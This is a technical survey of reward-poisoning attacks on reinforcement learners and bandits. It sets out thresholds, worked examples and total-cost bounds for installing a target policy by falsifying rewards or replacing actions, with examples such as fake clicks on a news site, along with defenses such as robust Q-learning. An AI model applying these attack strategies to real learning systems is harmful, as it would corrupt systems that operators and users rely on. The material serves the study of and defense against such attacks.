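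Limiting where an attacker can change costs has a different effect from limiting how much it can change them. Huang and Zhu show that an attacker who can falsify costs only at the highest water level, but by as much as necessary, can still install a policy that also makes the learner choose the wrong action at the lowest level, regardless of the true costs there. This is possible because the costs at the highest level affect the value of every action that might lead to it.

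Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement that the false costs be consistent. Huang and Zhu compare the limits of two learning processes, and those limits exist only if the false costs are stable. Zhang and colleagues instead use two imaginary learners that bound the real one in every round.

### A threshold above which an attack exists

To prove that a large enough Δ is sufficient, Zhang and colleagues use the construction behind Ma and colleagues' upper bound for planners. In every state where the attacker has a preference, they raise the true Q-values of target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lower all others by the same amount and compute the rewards that produce this table. The target actions come out first if 2Δ/(1 + γ) is larger than the largest gap, which means that Δ has to exceed

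Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × (largest gap of a target action).

No reward changes by more than Δ. The change in a reward equals the change in the corresponding Q-value minus γ times the average change in the value of the next state. Q-values and state values each change by at most Δ/(1 + γ), so the reward changes by at most (1 + γ) × Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ.

The false rewards stay the same throughout, so Q-learning converges to the constructed table. In that table, the target actions have the highest values by a positive margin, so they rank first permanently once the learner's estimates are close enough to the table. Zhang and colleagues use a known result on how fast Q-learning converges to prove that the expected number of off-target rounds, J, is finite.

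The same gap appears in Δ₂ and Δ₃, so for any target policy that isn't already optimal

Δ₃/Δ₂ = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the upper bound is 19 times the lower bound, the same ratio as between Ma and colleagues' bounds for planners. With no margin, the two pairs of bounds have identical formulas. The advance is that the lower bound now also holds for an attacker who adapts to the learner round by round.

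### The five-state chain

Zhang and colleagues calculate the thresholds for their five-cell corridor, in which the attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall in the leftmost cell and go right everywhere else. Their figures are consistent with a reward of 0.9 for the final move, which is 1 for reaching the goal minus the usual penalty of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values are then as follows.

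| Cell | Going right | Going left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-most | 0.385 | 0.247 | 0.139 |
| second | 0.539 | 0.247 | 0.292 |
| third | 0.710 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| fourth | 0.900 | 0.539 | 0.361 |

From the left-most cell, the learner receives a reward of −0.1 for each of three moves and 0.9 for the fourth, so its discounted return is −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 × 0.9 = 0.385. If it walks into the wall first, it receives an extra −0.1 and the other rewards arrive a round later, so the return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.247.

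The target policy differs from the optimal one only at the left-most cell, which also has the smallest gap, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ both equal 0.05 × 0.1385 = 0.0069. Δ₃ is 0.95 × 0.1385 = 0.132. No other wrong policy on this chain has a lower Δ₂. For example, a target policy that turns back at the fourth cell has a Δ₂ of 0.018.

Calculating the imaginary learners' values more exactly raises the safety threshold on this chain. The formula Δ/(1 − γ) assumes that bonuses go on forever, but an episode on the chain ends at the goal. The goal is four moves from the left-most cell, so a penalty of Δ per move lowers the value of going right by only (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)Δ = 3.44Δ, compared with 10Δ under the formula. A bonus of Δ per move raises the value of walking into the wall once and then going right by about 4.10Δ. The two values meet when the combined change, 7.54Δ, equals the original gap of 0.1385,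 which gives Δ ≈ 0.018. The same method of proof therefore shows that the learner is safe against changes more than two and a half times as large as the published Δ₂.

The upper bound also changes slightly. A fixed attack can add c to the reward for walking into the wall and subtract c from the reward for every move to the right. Walking into the wall forever is then worth 10c − 1, and going right is worth 0.385 − 3.44c. These are equal at c ≈ 0.103, so fixed changes slightly larger than that install the target, and smaller ones cannot. If attacks that change over time are included, the threshold for the chain lies between 0.018 and 0.103.

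### How loose the two ends are

The source of the slack is easier to see in the one-state environment, where the target action has a reward of 0.4 and the other has a reward of 1. The gap between the two actions is 0.6 at any discount factor. Zhang and colleagues don't work through this case, but at γ = 0.9 their formulas give Δ₂ = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and Δ₃ = 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. A fixed alteration succeeds once its size is just above 0.3, the same minimum as against a planner.

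The safety threshold is too low for fixed attacks because the bound on Q-values treats each entry separately. It allows the first action's value to fall as though the attacker cut every later reward, and the target action's value to rise as though the attacker increased every later reward. But both actions lead to the same state, so a fixed attack changes their later rewards equally. It can shift one action's value relative to the other's by only 2Δ, while the bound allows for 2Δ/(1 − γ).

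Δ₃ is too high because the construction keeps the Q-values close to the true ones, which the attack doesn't require. The true Q-values are 10 and 9.4, and at the threshold the construction sets both to 9.7. With a single state, an action must pay 0.97 per round to have a Q-value of 9.7, so the construction raises the target action's reward by 0.57 and lowers the other's by only 0.03. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.3 also makes the two actions equal, but reduces both Q-values to 7. This drop doesn't affect the learner's choice, because it only compares its actions with one another.

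Both thresholds are looser for a more patient learner. At γ = 0.99 they are 0.003 and 0.597, but the smallest fixed alteration is still 0.3.

The radius for the reservoir example has the same kind of slack. Suppose the attacker lowers the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level by c and raises every other cost by c. Opening the valve there now costs 5c more in the long run. Shutting it once and then returning to the old policy costs c less in the first round and 4c more afterwards, or 3c more in total. The attack therefore narrows the gap between the two actions by 2c. Closing it requires c = 17.66, five times the radius that Huang and Zhu calculated.

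The table below collects the examples. Its middle column comes from solving each environment's value equations under a fixed alteration of all rewards or costs.

| Environment | γ | Δ₂ | Smallest fixed alteration | Δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, rewards 1 and 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| News site, gossip for fresh visitors | 0.9 | 0.0085 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Five-cell chain | 0.9 | 0.0069 | 0.103 | 0.132 |
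| Reservoir | 0.8 | 3.53 | 17.66 | 31.8 |

In these examples the safety threshold is between 5 and 15 times smaller than what a fixed attack needs, and Δ₃ is at most about four times too large. The middle column applies only to attacks that keep the same false rewards throughout. An attack that changes over time might succeed with less, and the theorem rules out such attacks only below Δ₂. Zhang and colleagues point out that the smallest feasible fixed attack lies below Δ₃ and can be found by solving an optimisation problem defined by Huang and Zhu's conditions on false costs. But that attack has one fixed size, while theirs grows with Δ and can use a larger allowance to build a larger lead.

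### What happened at four values of Δ

Zhang and colleagues ran attacks on the chain with Δ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, repeating each 100,000-round run 1,000 times. They used their hand-built attacks and others found by TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. TD3 chose δ in each round and was penalized whenever non-target actions had the highest values in the victim's Q-table. One version received only the current state, action and next state as input, and another also received the Q-table.

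All the attacks kept the number of off-target rounds far below 100,000 at every value of Δ, including 0.1, which is less than Δ₃. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the sufficient thresholds aren't tight. The size of Δ mattered most for the attacks that read the Q-table. At Δ = 1 the best of them needed 13 rounds to install the target permanently, but at 0.1 they did no better than attacks that ignored the table. Attacks without access to the table were slow at every Δ and gained little from a larger one. The theory doesn't explain where between 0.1 and 1 the advantage of reading the table appears.

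A fixed attack with Δ = 0.1 shouldn't be able to hold the target policy indefinitely, because no fixed alteration below about 0.103 makes that policy optimal on this chain. The learner also rarely visits the left-most cell, so a preference there can last for thousands of rounds before the learner has a chance to revise it. Seeing few off-target rounds in a run of 100,000 at Δ = 0.1 is therefore weaker evidence than a finite J, which requires the target to hold permanently.

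The experiments also used a constant learning rate of α = 0.9, while the theorems assume rates that shrink. This doesn't undermine the safety thresholds on the chain, because moves and rewards there involve no chance and the imaginary learners converge even with a constant learning rate. On the news site, however, a single fresh visitor who fails to click would lower the estimate for in-depth reports from 5.00 to 4.55, below the 4.83 for gossip. The learner's preferred policy would keep changing even without an attacker, so a guarantee that it eventually settles on the best policy would be false.

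The experiments support the existence of attacks at moderate Δ. They don't test the claim that small changes must fail, because the smallest of the four Δ values is 14 times Δ₂, so that claim rests on the proof.

### Limiting the share of altered rewards

Research since 2020 has done little to narrow the interval between Δ₂ and Δ₃. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover Δ₃ as a special case of their condition, but their tight characterisation is of total cost. Other work does not limit the size of each perturbation, but limits how many rewards the attacker may alter.

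Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that such an attacker can cause arbitrarily large errors in ordinary Q-learning by altering a small share of the rewards. The learner averages the rewards it receives, so changing one reward in a hundred by 1,000 shifts the average by 10.

A learner that screens its rewards can do much better. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), Maity and Mitra consider an adversary that can alter each reward with a fixed probability below one half, setting it to any number. Their learner stores past rewards for each state-action pair, trims the extremes before averaging, and rejects averages outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. As the run gets longer, the error in its Q-values shrinks to a remainder proportional to the square root of the share of altered rewards. Maity and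 Mitra also prove that no learner can avoid an error of this order.

The square root arises because honest rewards can be rare and large. Suppose a reward is 10 in 1% of rounds and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the true reward is instead always 0, an adversary who controls 1% of the rewards can reproduce this pattern exactly, and the learner cannot distinguish the two cases with any amount of data. In general, an adversary who controls a share x of the rewards can use the same attack to shift the average by about σ√x, where σ is the standard deviation of the imitated rewards. At γ = 0.9, the Q-values can move by ten times that.

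*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) improves the guarantee. When the adversary corrupts only rewards, the remaining error is of order σ√x/(1 − γ), which matches the lower bound. Unlike the earlier guarantee, the new one does not weaken when some state-action pairs are rarely visited.

As before, the learner ranks the best action first in every state if every Q-value is off by less than half the smallest gap. By these results, a screening learner meets this condition when the share of altered rewards is small compared with the square of (1 − γ) × gap/σ. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is different because it may alter every reward by a little, and trimming extremes does not help when all the rewards have moved together.

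### Whether larger gaps protect a learner

Based on Δ₁, Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against the attack by designing rewards so that the best actions beat the others by a wide margin. The easiest way to widen these margins is to multiply all rewards by a constant. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) shows in a lemma that this multiplies every Q-value by the same constant and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Multiplying by ten therefore makes all the gaps, and all three thresholds, ten times as large.

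Multiplying the rewards by ten helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same. It would, for instance, if a filter applied after the scaling rejected any reward more than 0.05 away from its expected value. But the operator could get the same protection by leaving the rewards alone and setting the filter to 0.005. If the attacker produces fake clicks, scaling doesn't help, because each fake click also counts ten times as much.

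The second situation may be common. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) notes that feedback in many systems consists of clicks or ratings, which have a fixed range. On the news site, erasing a click changes a reward by 1, which is over a hundred times the Δ₁ of 0.0085, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change that ratio. The per-step guarantee is useful against an attacker who can only slightly change a finely graded number, such as a sensor reading, but it doesn't protect a site that learns from raw clicks.

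Potential-based reward shaping, a standard method of speeding up learning, doesn't widen the gaps either. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that this shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. The shaping therefore preserves the optimal policy and leaves Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ unchanged.

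To widen the gaps relative to the range of rewards, the designer has to reward good actions more compared with bad ones. On the news site, a reward of 1 for every in-depth report and 0 for all gossip would increase the smallest gap from 0.17 to 1, and Δ₁ from 0.0085 to 0.05. But the designer would need to know in advance that in-depth reports are best, and the site was using a learner to find that out.

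A designer may still know that one particular action is disastrous, and penalising it heavily raises Δ₂ for every target policy that includes it. Huang and Zhu give Q-values for two versions of their reservoir example, with penalties of 9 and 30 for shutting the valve at the highest level. The heavier penalty raises the gap from 14.3 to 35.3 and the lower bound on the attacker's changes from 1.43 to 3.53. The learner avoids the penalty once it has learned to keep the valve open, but incurs it whenever it shuts the valve while exploring.

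## Which policies are out of reach when rewards must stay within a fixed range?

An attacker who can write any numbers into the reward table, including negative ones, can make any policy optimal for a planner. But clicks and star ratings have a limited set of values. A site that records a click as 1 and everything else as 0 can discard a reward of −3, so a poisoned reward must be a value that a real one could take. Rangi and colleagues study attackers under this restriction in episodic environments, where both true and poisoned rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

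### Range limits and per-step bounds

If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker can change a true reward r by any δ with −r ≤ δ ≤ 1 − r, so a reward can fall only by its own value. A per-step bound Δ permits the same change whatever the true reward was, and the result may leave the range. With Δ = 0.5, an attacker can turn 0.2 into −0.3 but cannot reduce a reward of 1 to 0. The range allows the second change but not the first. The range is also easier to enforce, because an operator needs to know only the scale, whereas enforcing Δ requires knowing roughly what each reward should have been.

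If rewards can't be negative, the most an attacker can do to an action is lower its average reward to 0. That is enough on the news site, where the attacker only has to erase one in five of fresh visitors' clicks on in-depth reports, but not on the video site, where an attacker who changes only the rewards of non-target actions would have to lower one from 0 to −9.

A fixed reward range alone does not put any policy out of reach. If an attacker sets the reward to 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action, the target policy earns the maximum in every round, and each departure from it loses 1, whatever the transitions are. But this attack changes the rewards of target actions, so its cost cannot be sublinear. The difficulty arises when the attacker must stay within the range and also leave the rewards of target actions unchanged.

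### The two-state counterexample

Rangi and colleagues prove that some targets then become impossible. Their example has two states, two actions and episodes of two steps.

| State | Action | Next state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 (stay) | s1 | 0.25 |
| s1 | a2 (switch) | s2 | 1 |
| s2 | a1 (stay) | s2 | 0.6 |
| s2 | a2 (switch) | s1 | 1 |

Without an attack, the learner does best by switching at both steps, which earns 2. The attacker wants it to stay in both states at both steps. To succeed, the attacker must make this target policy strictly better, from every state and at every step, than any policy that acts differently.

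A learner that starts in s1 and stays twice receives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker can't change this total because both are target actions. If the learner switches at the first step instead, the attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0 but no lower. The learner is then in s2 with one step left, where staying gives a reward of 0.6. The attacker can't change this reward either, because staying is the target action there. Switching and then staying therefore yields at least 0.6, which is at least 0.1 more than the target policy yields. This holds however much the attacker knows about the environment.

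Without the floor at 0, the attack would be easy. Under the true rewards, switching and then staying is worth 1.6, so the target disadvantage χ is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. The attacker would need to cut the reward for switching by slightly more than 1.1, to just below −0.1, but the range allows a cut of at most 1.

The same reasoning settles the question for any target policy in a known environment whose rewards the attacker can set separately. A non-target-only attack within the range can make the target policy strictly best everywhere only if, in every state s, at every step and for every non-target action a,

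value of following the target from s > average value of following the target from the next state after a.

Both values use the true rewards, and the right-hand side is the return from a single deviation that receives zero reward. With discounting, the right-hand side must be multiplied by γ. If the condition holds, the attacker can succeed by setting the rewards for all non-target actions to 0. Rangi and colleagues work out only the first row of the next table, but the condition also applies to the other policies that act the same way at both steps.

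| Target in s1 | Target in s2 | From s1: target / unpaid deviation | From s2: target / unpaid deviation | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0.5 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 0.25 | no |
| stay | switch | 0.5 / 1 | 1.25 / 1 | no |
| switch | stay | 1.6 / 1 | 1.2 / 1 | yes |
| switch | switch | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | yes |

Both unreachable policies would keep the learner in s1, where staying pays little and the way out leads to better rewards.

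Longer episodes make this worse for the attacker. Over ten steps, staying in s1 earns a total of 2.5, while switching to s2 for zero reward and staying there for the other nine steps earns 5.4. The learner gives up one step's reward to switch, then collects the better reward at every later step. If rewards had no lower limit, the attacker would need to set the reward for switching below −2.9 to keep the learner in s1.

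### How the result depends on where episodes start

The non-target-only rule is meant to keep the total cost sublinear, which requires it only in states that the target policy visits. Rangi and colleagues apply it to every state. They let episodes start in a fixed or random state, and the counterexample doesn't specify which. The theorem holds either way, because it requires the target policy to be best in every state. But further calculations with the same rewards show that the practical consequences depend on how episodes start.

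Suppose every episode starts in s1. The target policy then never reaches s2, so the attacker can break the rule there. It cuts the reward for staying in s2 from 0.6 to 0.4 and the reward for switching, in both states, to 0. Leaving s1 now earns at most 0.4, and staying earns 0.5. The target policy is best in both states and at both steps, and every reward is within the range.

The attacker incurs a cost only in episodes where the learner deviates. If the learner switches and then stays, the attacker's cost is 1.2 and the learner loses 0.1 in poisoned rewards. For every other deviation, the attacker's cost is at most four times the learner's loss. The total cost is therefore at most 12 times the learner's regret, or 12,000 if the regret is 1,000 over a million episodes. Cutting the reward for staying in s2 to 0.1 instead reduces the multiple from 12 to four, because the learner then loses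 more when it deviates.

If every episode starts in s2, the attacker doesn't need to break the rule. When both switches give a reward of 0, staying in s2 yields 1.2 and leaving yields at most 0.25. The target policy is suboptimal only in s1 with two steps left, a situation the learner never reaches. The attack still fails by the theorem's definition, although a no-regret learner would follow the target policy in nearly all episodes.

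The obstacle applies when a fixed share of episodes starts in each state. The attacker has to close the 0.1 shortfall by raising the reward for staying in s1, lowering the second-step reward for staying in s2, or both. The target policy keeps collecting all of these rewards, so the attacker has to keep altering them. If half the episodes start in each state, even a tie requires changing rewards by an average of at least 0.05 per episode, however long the attack lasts. Over a million episodes, that adds up to at least 50,000.

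This permanent cost depends on how often episodes start in the rarer state. Suppose only 1% of episodes start in s2, and the attacker cuts the second-step reward there by 0.2 to give the target policy a margin of 0.1. This costs 0.002 per episode, or 2,000 over a million episodes, while the learner's deviations might cost up to 12,000. If regret grows like the square root of T, the permanent cost overtakes that bound only after about 36 million episodes. The counterexample rules out a sublinear cost when episodes start in both states, but an attacker with a large enough budget can still install the policy.

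An attacker who wants only to keep the largest single change small can install the target policy by moving all four average rewards close to 0.625, with the rewards for staying slightly above that value and the rewards for switching slightly below it. No average then changes by much more than 0.375, and all four stay within the range.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' general test gives this example a value of −0.1. They hold the target's rewards fixed only in states that the target policy visits, which in some environments means every state. On the video site, random jumps keep bringing visitors to channel X whatever the software chooses. An attacker who may alter every reward can install the target there with a largest change of about 0.47, compared with 0.45 if rewards could go below zero. But the attacker would have to keep altering the rewards for watching X and Y for as long as the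 site runs.

### Why a one-state problem has no such obstacle

In a bandit, every action leads back to the same state, so deviating from the target action can't take the learner to a better state. The target action is therefore better than a deviation whenever its own reward is above 0.

The four researchers behind the two-state counterexample had already studied this case. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, analyse an attacker who reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner takes a non-target action. This attacker needs to know neither the average rewards nor the learner's algorithm. Its cost follows from the learner's regret:

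1. Let the target pay μ on average, and let there be K actions. The learner sees one action that pays μ and K − 1 actions that pay nothing.
2. A good bandit algorithm has a regret of order (K − 1) · log T/μ in this situation.
3. Each off-target choice loses μ, so the learner makes at most about (K − 1) · log T/μ² of them.
4. Each of these choices costs the attacker at most 1, so the total cost is of the same order.

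The floor still matters because it limits how bad the attacker can make the other actions look. Installing an article with a click rate of 0.1 may cost 16 times as much as installing one with a rate of 0.4. The paper also describes a milder attack, which lowers each better action's reward by about twice its estimated lead over the target. This attack can require rewards below the floor. For example, if the better action averages 1 and the target averages 0.4, the attack has to lower the better action's average to −0.2.

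### Bounded and unbounded rewards in bandits

Unbounded rewards make attacks on bandits cheaper, because the attacker can use a few very large cuts. UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, shows why. For each action it adds a bonus to the average reward so far and then takes the action with the highest total. In the version that Rangi and colleagues analyse for bandits, the bonus after N tries of an action is

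√(8 · log t / N),

where t is the current round. The bonus grows slowly while an action goes untried, so UCB eventually tries it again.

With rewards between 0 and 1, an action's average can't fall below 0, so its average plus its bonus is always at least as large as the bonus. An action with few tries therefore eventually overtakes the target, however much the attacker has lowered its rewards. Rangi and colleagues prove that in a long enough run UCB tries every action at least log(T/2) times, even if an adversary picks all the rewards. Over a million rounds, that is at least 13 times each. They use this to prove that UCB's regret stays sublinear if the total change to rewards grows more slowly than log T, by a fixed power. The zeroing attack's total change is of order log T, so its growth rate can't be reduced much.

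Without a floor on rewards, the attacker can cut an action's average so deeply after a few tries that the bonus doesn't make up for it before the run ends. The bonus after a single try is of order √(log T), and so is the necessary cut. Jun and colleagues found that their attack on UCB has a cost of order log T if the attacker holds competing actions a moderate, fixed distance below the target. If the distance instead grows like √(log T), the cost is only of order K · σ · √(log T), ignoring smaller factors, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves a lower bound on the cost of attacking UCB that also grows like √(log T).

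For a million rounds, log T is 13.8 and √(log T) is 3.7, so the floor makes only a modest difference in a bandit. Bounding the rewards matters far more when there are several states and actions affect which one comes next. Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker who alters only rewards can install any policy at a cost of order √T if rewards are unbounded, but that some policies cannot be installed at sublinear cost if rewards are bounded.

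### Targets that pay close to the minimum

Even in a bandit, an attacker who only sets the other actions' rewards to 0, the minimum, can at best produce a tie if the target action's reward is also 0. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study targets close to this limit under a different attack. The learner starts with a file of past records, and the attacker can only add fake records to it before training begins. Every fake reward must be valid, and they measure the attack by the number of fake records added.

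When the target's average is well above the minimum, fake bad reviews of its competitors are enough, and the cost against UCB is of order K · log T. When the target pays almost the minimum, the attacker also has to give it fake good reviews. To keep the target's average ahead by ρ until the end of the run, it needs a number of good reviews proportional to ρT, because genuine rewards dilute them. It also needs a number of bad reviews proportional to log T/ρ² for each competitor, to shrink that competitor's bonus to about ρ. A larger lead therefore requires more good reviews and fewer bad ones. The total is smallest when ρ is of order (K · log T/T)^(1/3), and the cost is then of order

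T^(2/3) · (K · log T)^(1/3),

with two thirds of the fake records going to the target. With ten actions and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the cost rises from about 140 records to about 52,000. Zeng and colleagues prove that no successful attack of this kind on UCB can have a lower order of cost.

This cost is still sublinear, even though the attacker promotes the target directly. The attacker only has to break a tie in the target's favor, so the lead ρ can shrink as runs get longer. In the two-state example, the target policy trails by a fixed 0.1, so the change needed to close that gap can't shrink in the same way.

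### Attackers who can also replace actions

Rangi and colleagues also consider a stronger attacker, who can replace the learner's action before it takes effect. Whenever the learner picks a non-target action, this attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner attributes that reward to the action it picked, but moves to the next state as though it had taken the target action. Non-target actions therefore no longer lead to better states than the target action does, which removes the obstacle just as having only one state does.

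In the two-state example, a learner that tries to leave s1 stays there and receives 0. If it then chooses to stay, it earns 0.25 over the episode instead of the 0.5 it would earn by following the target throughout. The learner loses exactly the reward that the attacker removed, so the expected total change to the rewards equals the learner's regret on the poisoned rewards. The number of replaced actions is at most that regret divided by the smallest average reward of any target action, which is 0.25 here. With a regret of 1,000, the attacker would change rewards by about 1,000 in total and replace at most about 4,000 actions.

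The theorem assumes that every action has a positive average reward. It also assumes that, with high probability and over long enough runs, the learner's regret without an attack is at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and a power of the episode length. Under these assumptions, an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm can install any policy, and both the total change to rewards and the number of replaced actions are of order √T. Rangi and colleagues argue that this order is the lowest possible, because one existing tamper-resistant learner keeps its regret sublinear against any attack whose total cost grows more slowly than √T.

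Replacing actions without also changing rewards isn't always enough to install a target policy. In s1, the attacker could turn a switch into a stay, but the learner would then receive the unaltered reward of 0.25 and earn 0.5 over the episode, the same as under the target policy. If the attacker let the switch go ahead, the learner would earn 1.6. The attacker can therefore produce a tie at best, and the theorem requires the learner to strictly prefer the target policy.

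This attack needs much deeper access than faking clicks does, because someone with a few thousand fake accounts can't change which article a news site shows. Rangi and colleagues give the example of drones patrolling a conservation area, where poachers might tamper with both the drones' feedback and the actions they carry out.

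## How much must an attacker spend over a whole training run?

If rewards have no floor, an attacker can make any target policy optimal for a learner with a table of states and actions by changing only the rewards of non-target actions. The attacker then changes rewards only in rounds when the learner deviates from the target. Because the target is the best policy under the poisoned rewards, each deviation loses reward. A no-regret learner therefore can't deviate often, which limits the attacker's total cost.

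### From regret to total cost

Rakhsha and colleagues prove this for learners that maximise average reward. The attacker supplies rewards under which the target policy beats every other policy by a margin m. Let ρ be the target policy's average reward per round, and let V and Q be its values under the poisoned rewards, with each round's reward measured relative to ρ.

1. Suppose the learner takes a non-target action a in state s and then returns to the target policy. It loses V(s) − Q(s, a). This loss equals the neighbour's shortfall in score divided by μ(s), the share of time the neighbour spends in s. The shortfall is at least m, so each deviation loses at least m/μmax, where μmax is the largest such share for any neighbour.
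2. The expected reward in a round is ρ, plus the value of the current state, minus the expected value of the next state, minus the loss from that round's action.
3. When these rewards are added up over T rounds, the state values cancel except for the first and the last. The losses therefore add up to the regret plus the value of the first state minus the value of the last, which is at most Regret + 2‖V‖∞.
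4. Dividing this total by the smallest loss per deviation gives a limit on the expected number of deviations:

K = (μmax/m) · (Regret + 2‖V‖∞).

No deviation costs the attacker more than the largest entry of χₘ, so the expected total cost is at most ‖χₘ‖∞ · K.

Suppose a learner has a regret of 2,000 over a million rounds, with μmax = 0.3, m = 0.1, ‖V‖∞ = 5 and ‖χₘ‖∞ = 0.5. The learner then deviates at most 3 × 2,010 = 6,030 times in expectation. The total cost is at most 3,015, or about 0.003 per round. If regret grows like √T, a run four times as long has a regret of 4,000 and a total cost of at most 6,015, so the bound on the cost per round falls by about half.

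The learner's true losses can be much larger than the attacker's cost. If the deepest cut in this example is in a state with μ = 0.3, the margin requires a cut of 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33, and the other 0.17 removes a rival's original lead. That lead was 0.17 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05 per round in score, so a learner that adopts the target gives up at least 0.05 per round, or about 50,000 over the run.

The argument fails if the attacker cannot make the target policy best without altering the target's own rewards. This can happen in linear environments, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that when it does, no attack of sublinear cost succeeds against LSVI-UCB, a no-regret learner.

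In their extended paper, Rakhsha and colleagues use a similar argument for discounted rewards, but count suboptimal steps instead of regret. A step is suboptimal if the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. When the target policy outperforms all others by a large enough margin, it is the only near-optimal policy, so every deviation from it is a suboptimal step. The total cost is then at most ‖χₘ‖∞ times the number of such steps. This bound is sublinear only if the learner's exploration falls to zero over time.

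### How large a margin to choose

With a larger margin m, the learner loses more reward each time it deviates, so it deviates less often. But a larger margin also requires deeper cuts, because χₘ contains the term m/μ(s). In the example, the deepest cut is 0.17 + m/0.3.

The learner's regret may also change with the margin, because regret bounds usually grow in proportion to the range of the rewards, and deeper cuts can widen that range. The last column of the table assumes that the true rewards have a range of 1, that the regret would be 2,000 at that range, and that each cut widens the range by its full depth.

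| Margin m | Deepest cut | Most deviations, regret 2,000 | Highest cost, regret 2,000 | Highest cost, regret growing with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 12,060 | 4,020 | 5,353 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 6,030 | 3,015 | 4,515 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 3,015 | 2,513 | 4,596 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 603 | 2,111 | 9,461 |

If regret is fixed, the bound on cost keeps falling toward 2,010 as the margin increases. But if regret grows with the range, the bound is lowest at a moderate margin, here between 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker who cares more about a quick takeover than about cost would still choose a larger margin, because the number of deviations continues to fall.

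The bound can be far too high when the largest cut is in a rarely visited state, because it applies that cut to every deviation. Suppose a rival scores 0.05 higher than the target but visits the relevant state in only 3% of rounds. With m = 0.1, the attacker has to cut the reward there by 0.15/0.03 = 5. If μmax is still 0.3 because of some other state, the bound rises to 30,150.

A deviation in the rare state also costs the learner more, however. It loses 0.1/0.03 = 3.33 in poisoned rewards, so the attacker pays 1.5 times what the learner loses, as it did when μ was 0.3. Comparing the two amounts for each state and action separately gives a tighter limit:

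total cost ≤ (1 + D/m) · (Regret + 2‖V‖∞),

where D is the largest lead in score that any neighbour originally has over the target, or zero if none leads. This limit is 3,015 in both examples. How rarely the learner visits a state therefore doesn't directly raise the total cost, although it does raise the largest single change.

### The cheapest edit for a planner is expensive against a learner

On the video site, the attack with the smallest maximum change alters the reward by 0.45 in every round. These changes total 450,000 over a million rounds, even though the attack only produces a tie.

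The non-target-only attack makes a much larger change to a single reward. With a margin of 0.1, it has to cut the reward for sending a visitor to X by 9 + 0.1 × 30 = 12. The learner loses 3 in poisoned rewards each time it makes that choice, so the total cost is at most about four times the regret. Over a million rounds, this attack could cost as much as the other one only if the regret exceeded about 110,000.

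Rakhsha and colleagues found the same contrast in their UCRL experiment on the four-state chain, which they ran 20 times with a margin of 0.1 and a reward of −2.5 in the fourth state. They tried two unrestricted attacks, one minimising the largest change in the reward table and the other minimising the sum of all the changes. The average cost of both stayed roughly constant, while that of the non-target-only attack fell toward zero. Minimising the sum didn't help because the sum counts the change to each table entry once, however often the learner collects that reward.

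The experiment supports the predicted growth rates, but Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable.

### Bandits and logarithmic cost

A bandit has only one state, so μmax is 1, V is zero, and the number of deviations is at most the regret divided by m. The margin keeps the target ahead by a fixed amount, so the regret of standard bandit algorithms is of order log T. The total cost is therefore also of order log T, as it was for the attack that reports zeros. Jun and colleagues prove this bound on cost for any algorithm with logarithmic regret, provided the attacker knows the average rewards and can lower each competing action's average to just below the target's.

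An attacker who doesn't know the actions' average rewards could subtract the same amount A from the reward of every action except the target. Jun and colleagues show that this works only if A is larger than the largest lead in average reward that any action has over the target. Otherwise, the learner settles on some other action. If A is larger than necessary, the attack still succeeds, but the attacker changes the rewards more than needed, because the total change is of order A · log T.

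The attacker can avoid guessing A by calculating each cut from the rewards so far. The first victim is an ε-greedy learner whose exploration rate falls over time. Whenever the learner tries a non-target action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that action's recorded average below the target's by a safety distance. This distance is twice the likely error in the target's average, which shrinks roughly like σ/√N after N tries of the target, where σ measures the noise. With high probability, the target's average won't later fall by more than this distance, so the learner takes other actions only when it explores at random.

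This explains why attacking a learner that explores less takes a smaller total change to the rewards. With K actions and an exploration rate of εₜ in round t, the learner randomly tries each non-target action about (ε₁ + ε₂ + ... + ε_T)/K times. Each time, the attacker changes the reward by roughly that action's lead over the target, plus an amount for noise.

Suppose there are two actions, and the better one has an average reward 1 higher than the target's. Over 100,000 rounds, a learner with an exploration rate of 1/t tries the better action at random about six times, so the main part of the attacker's cost is about 6. With a rate of 1/√t, both the number of tries and the cost rise to about 315, because the attacker has to corrupt the reward each time the learner tries the better action.

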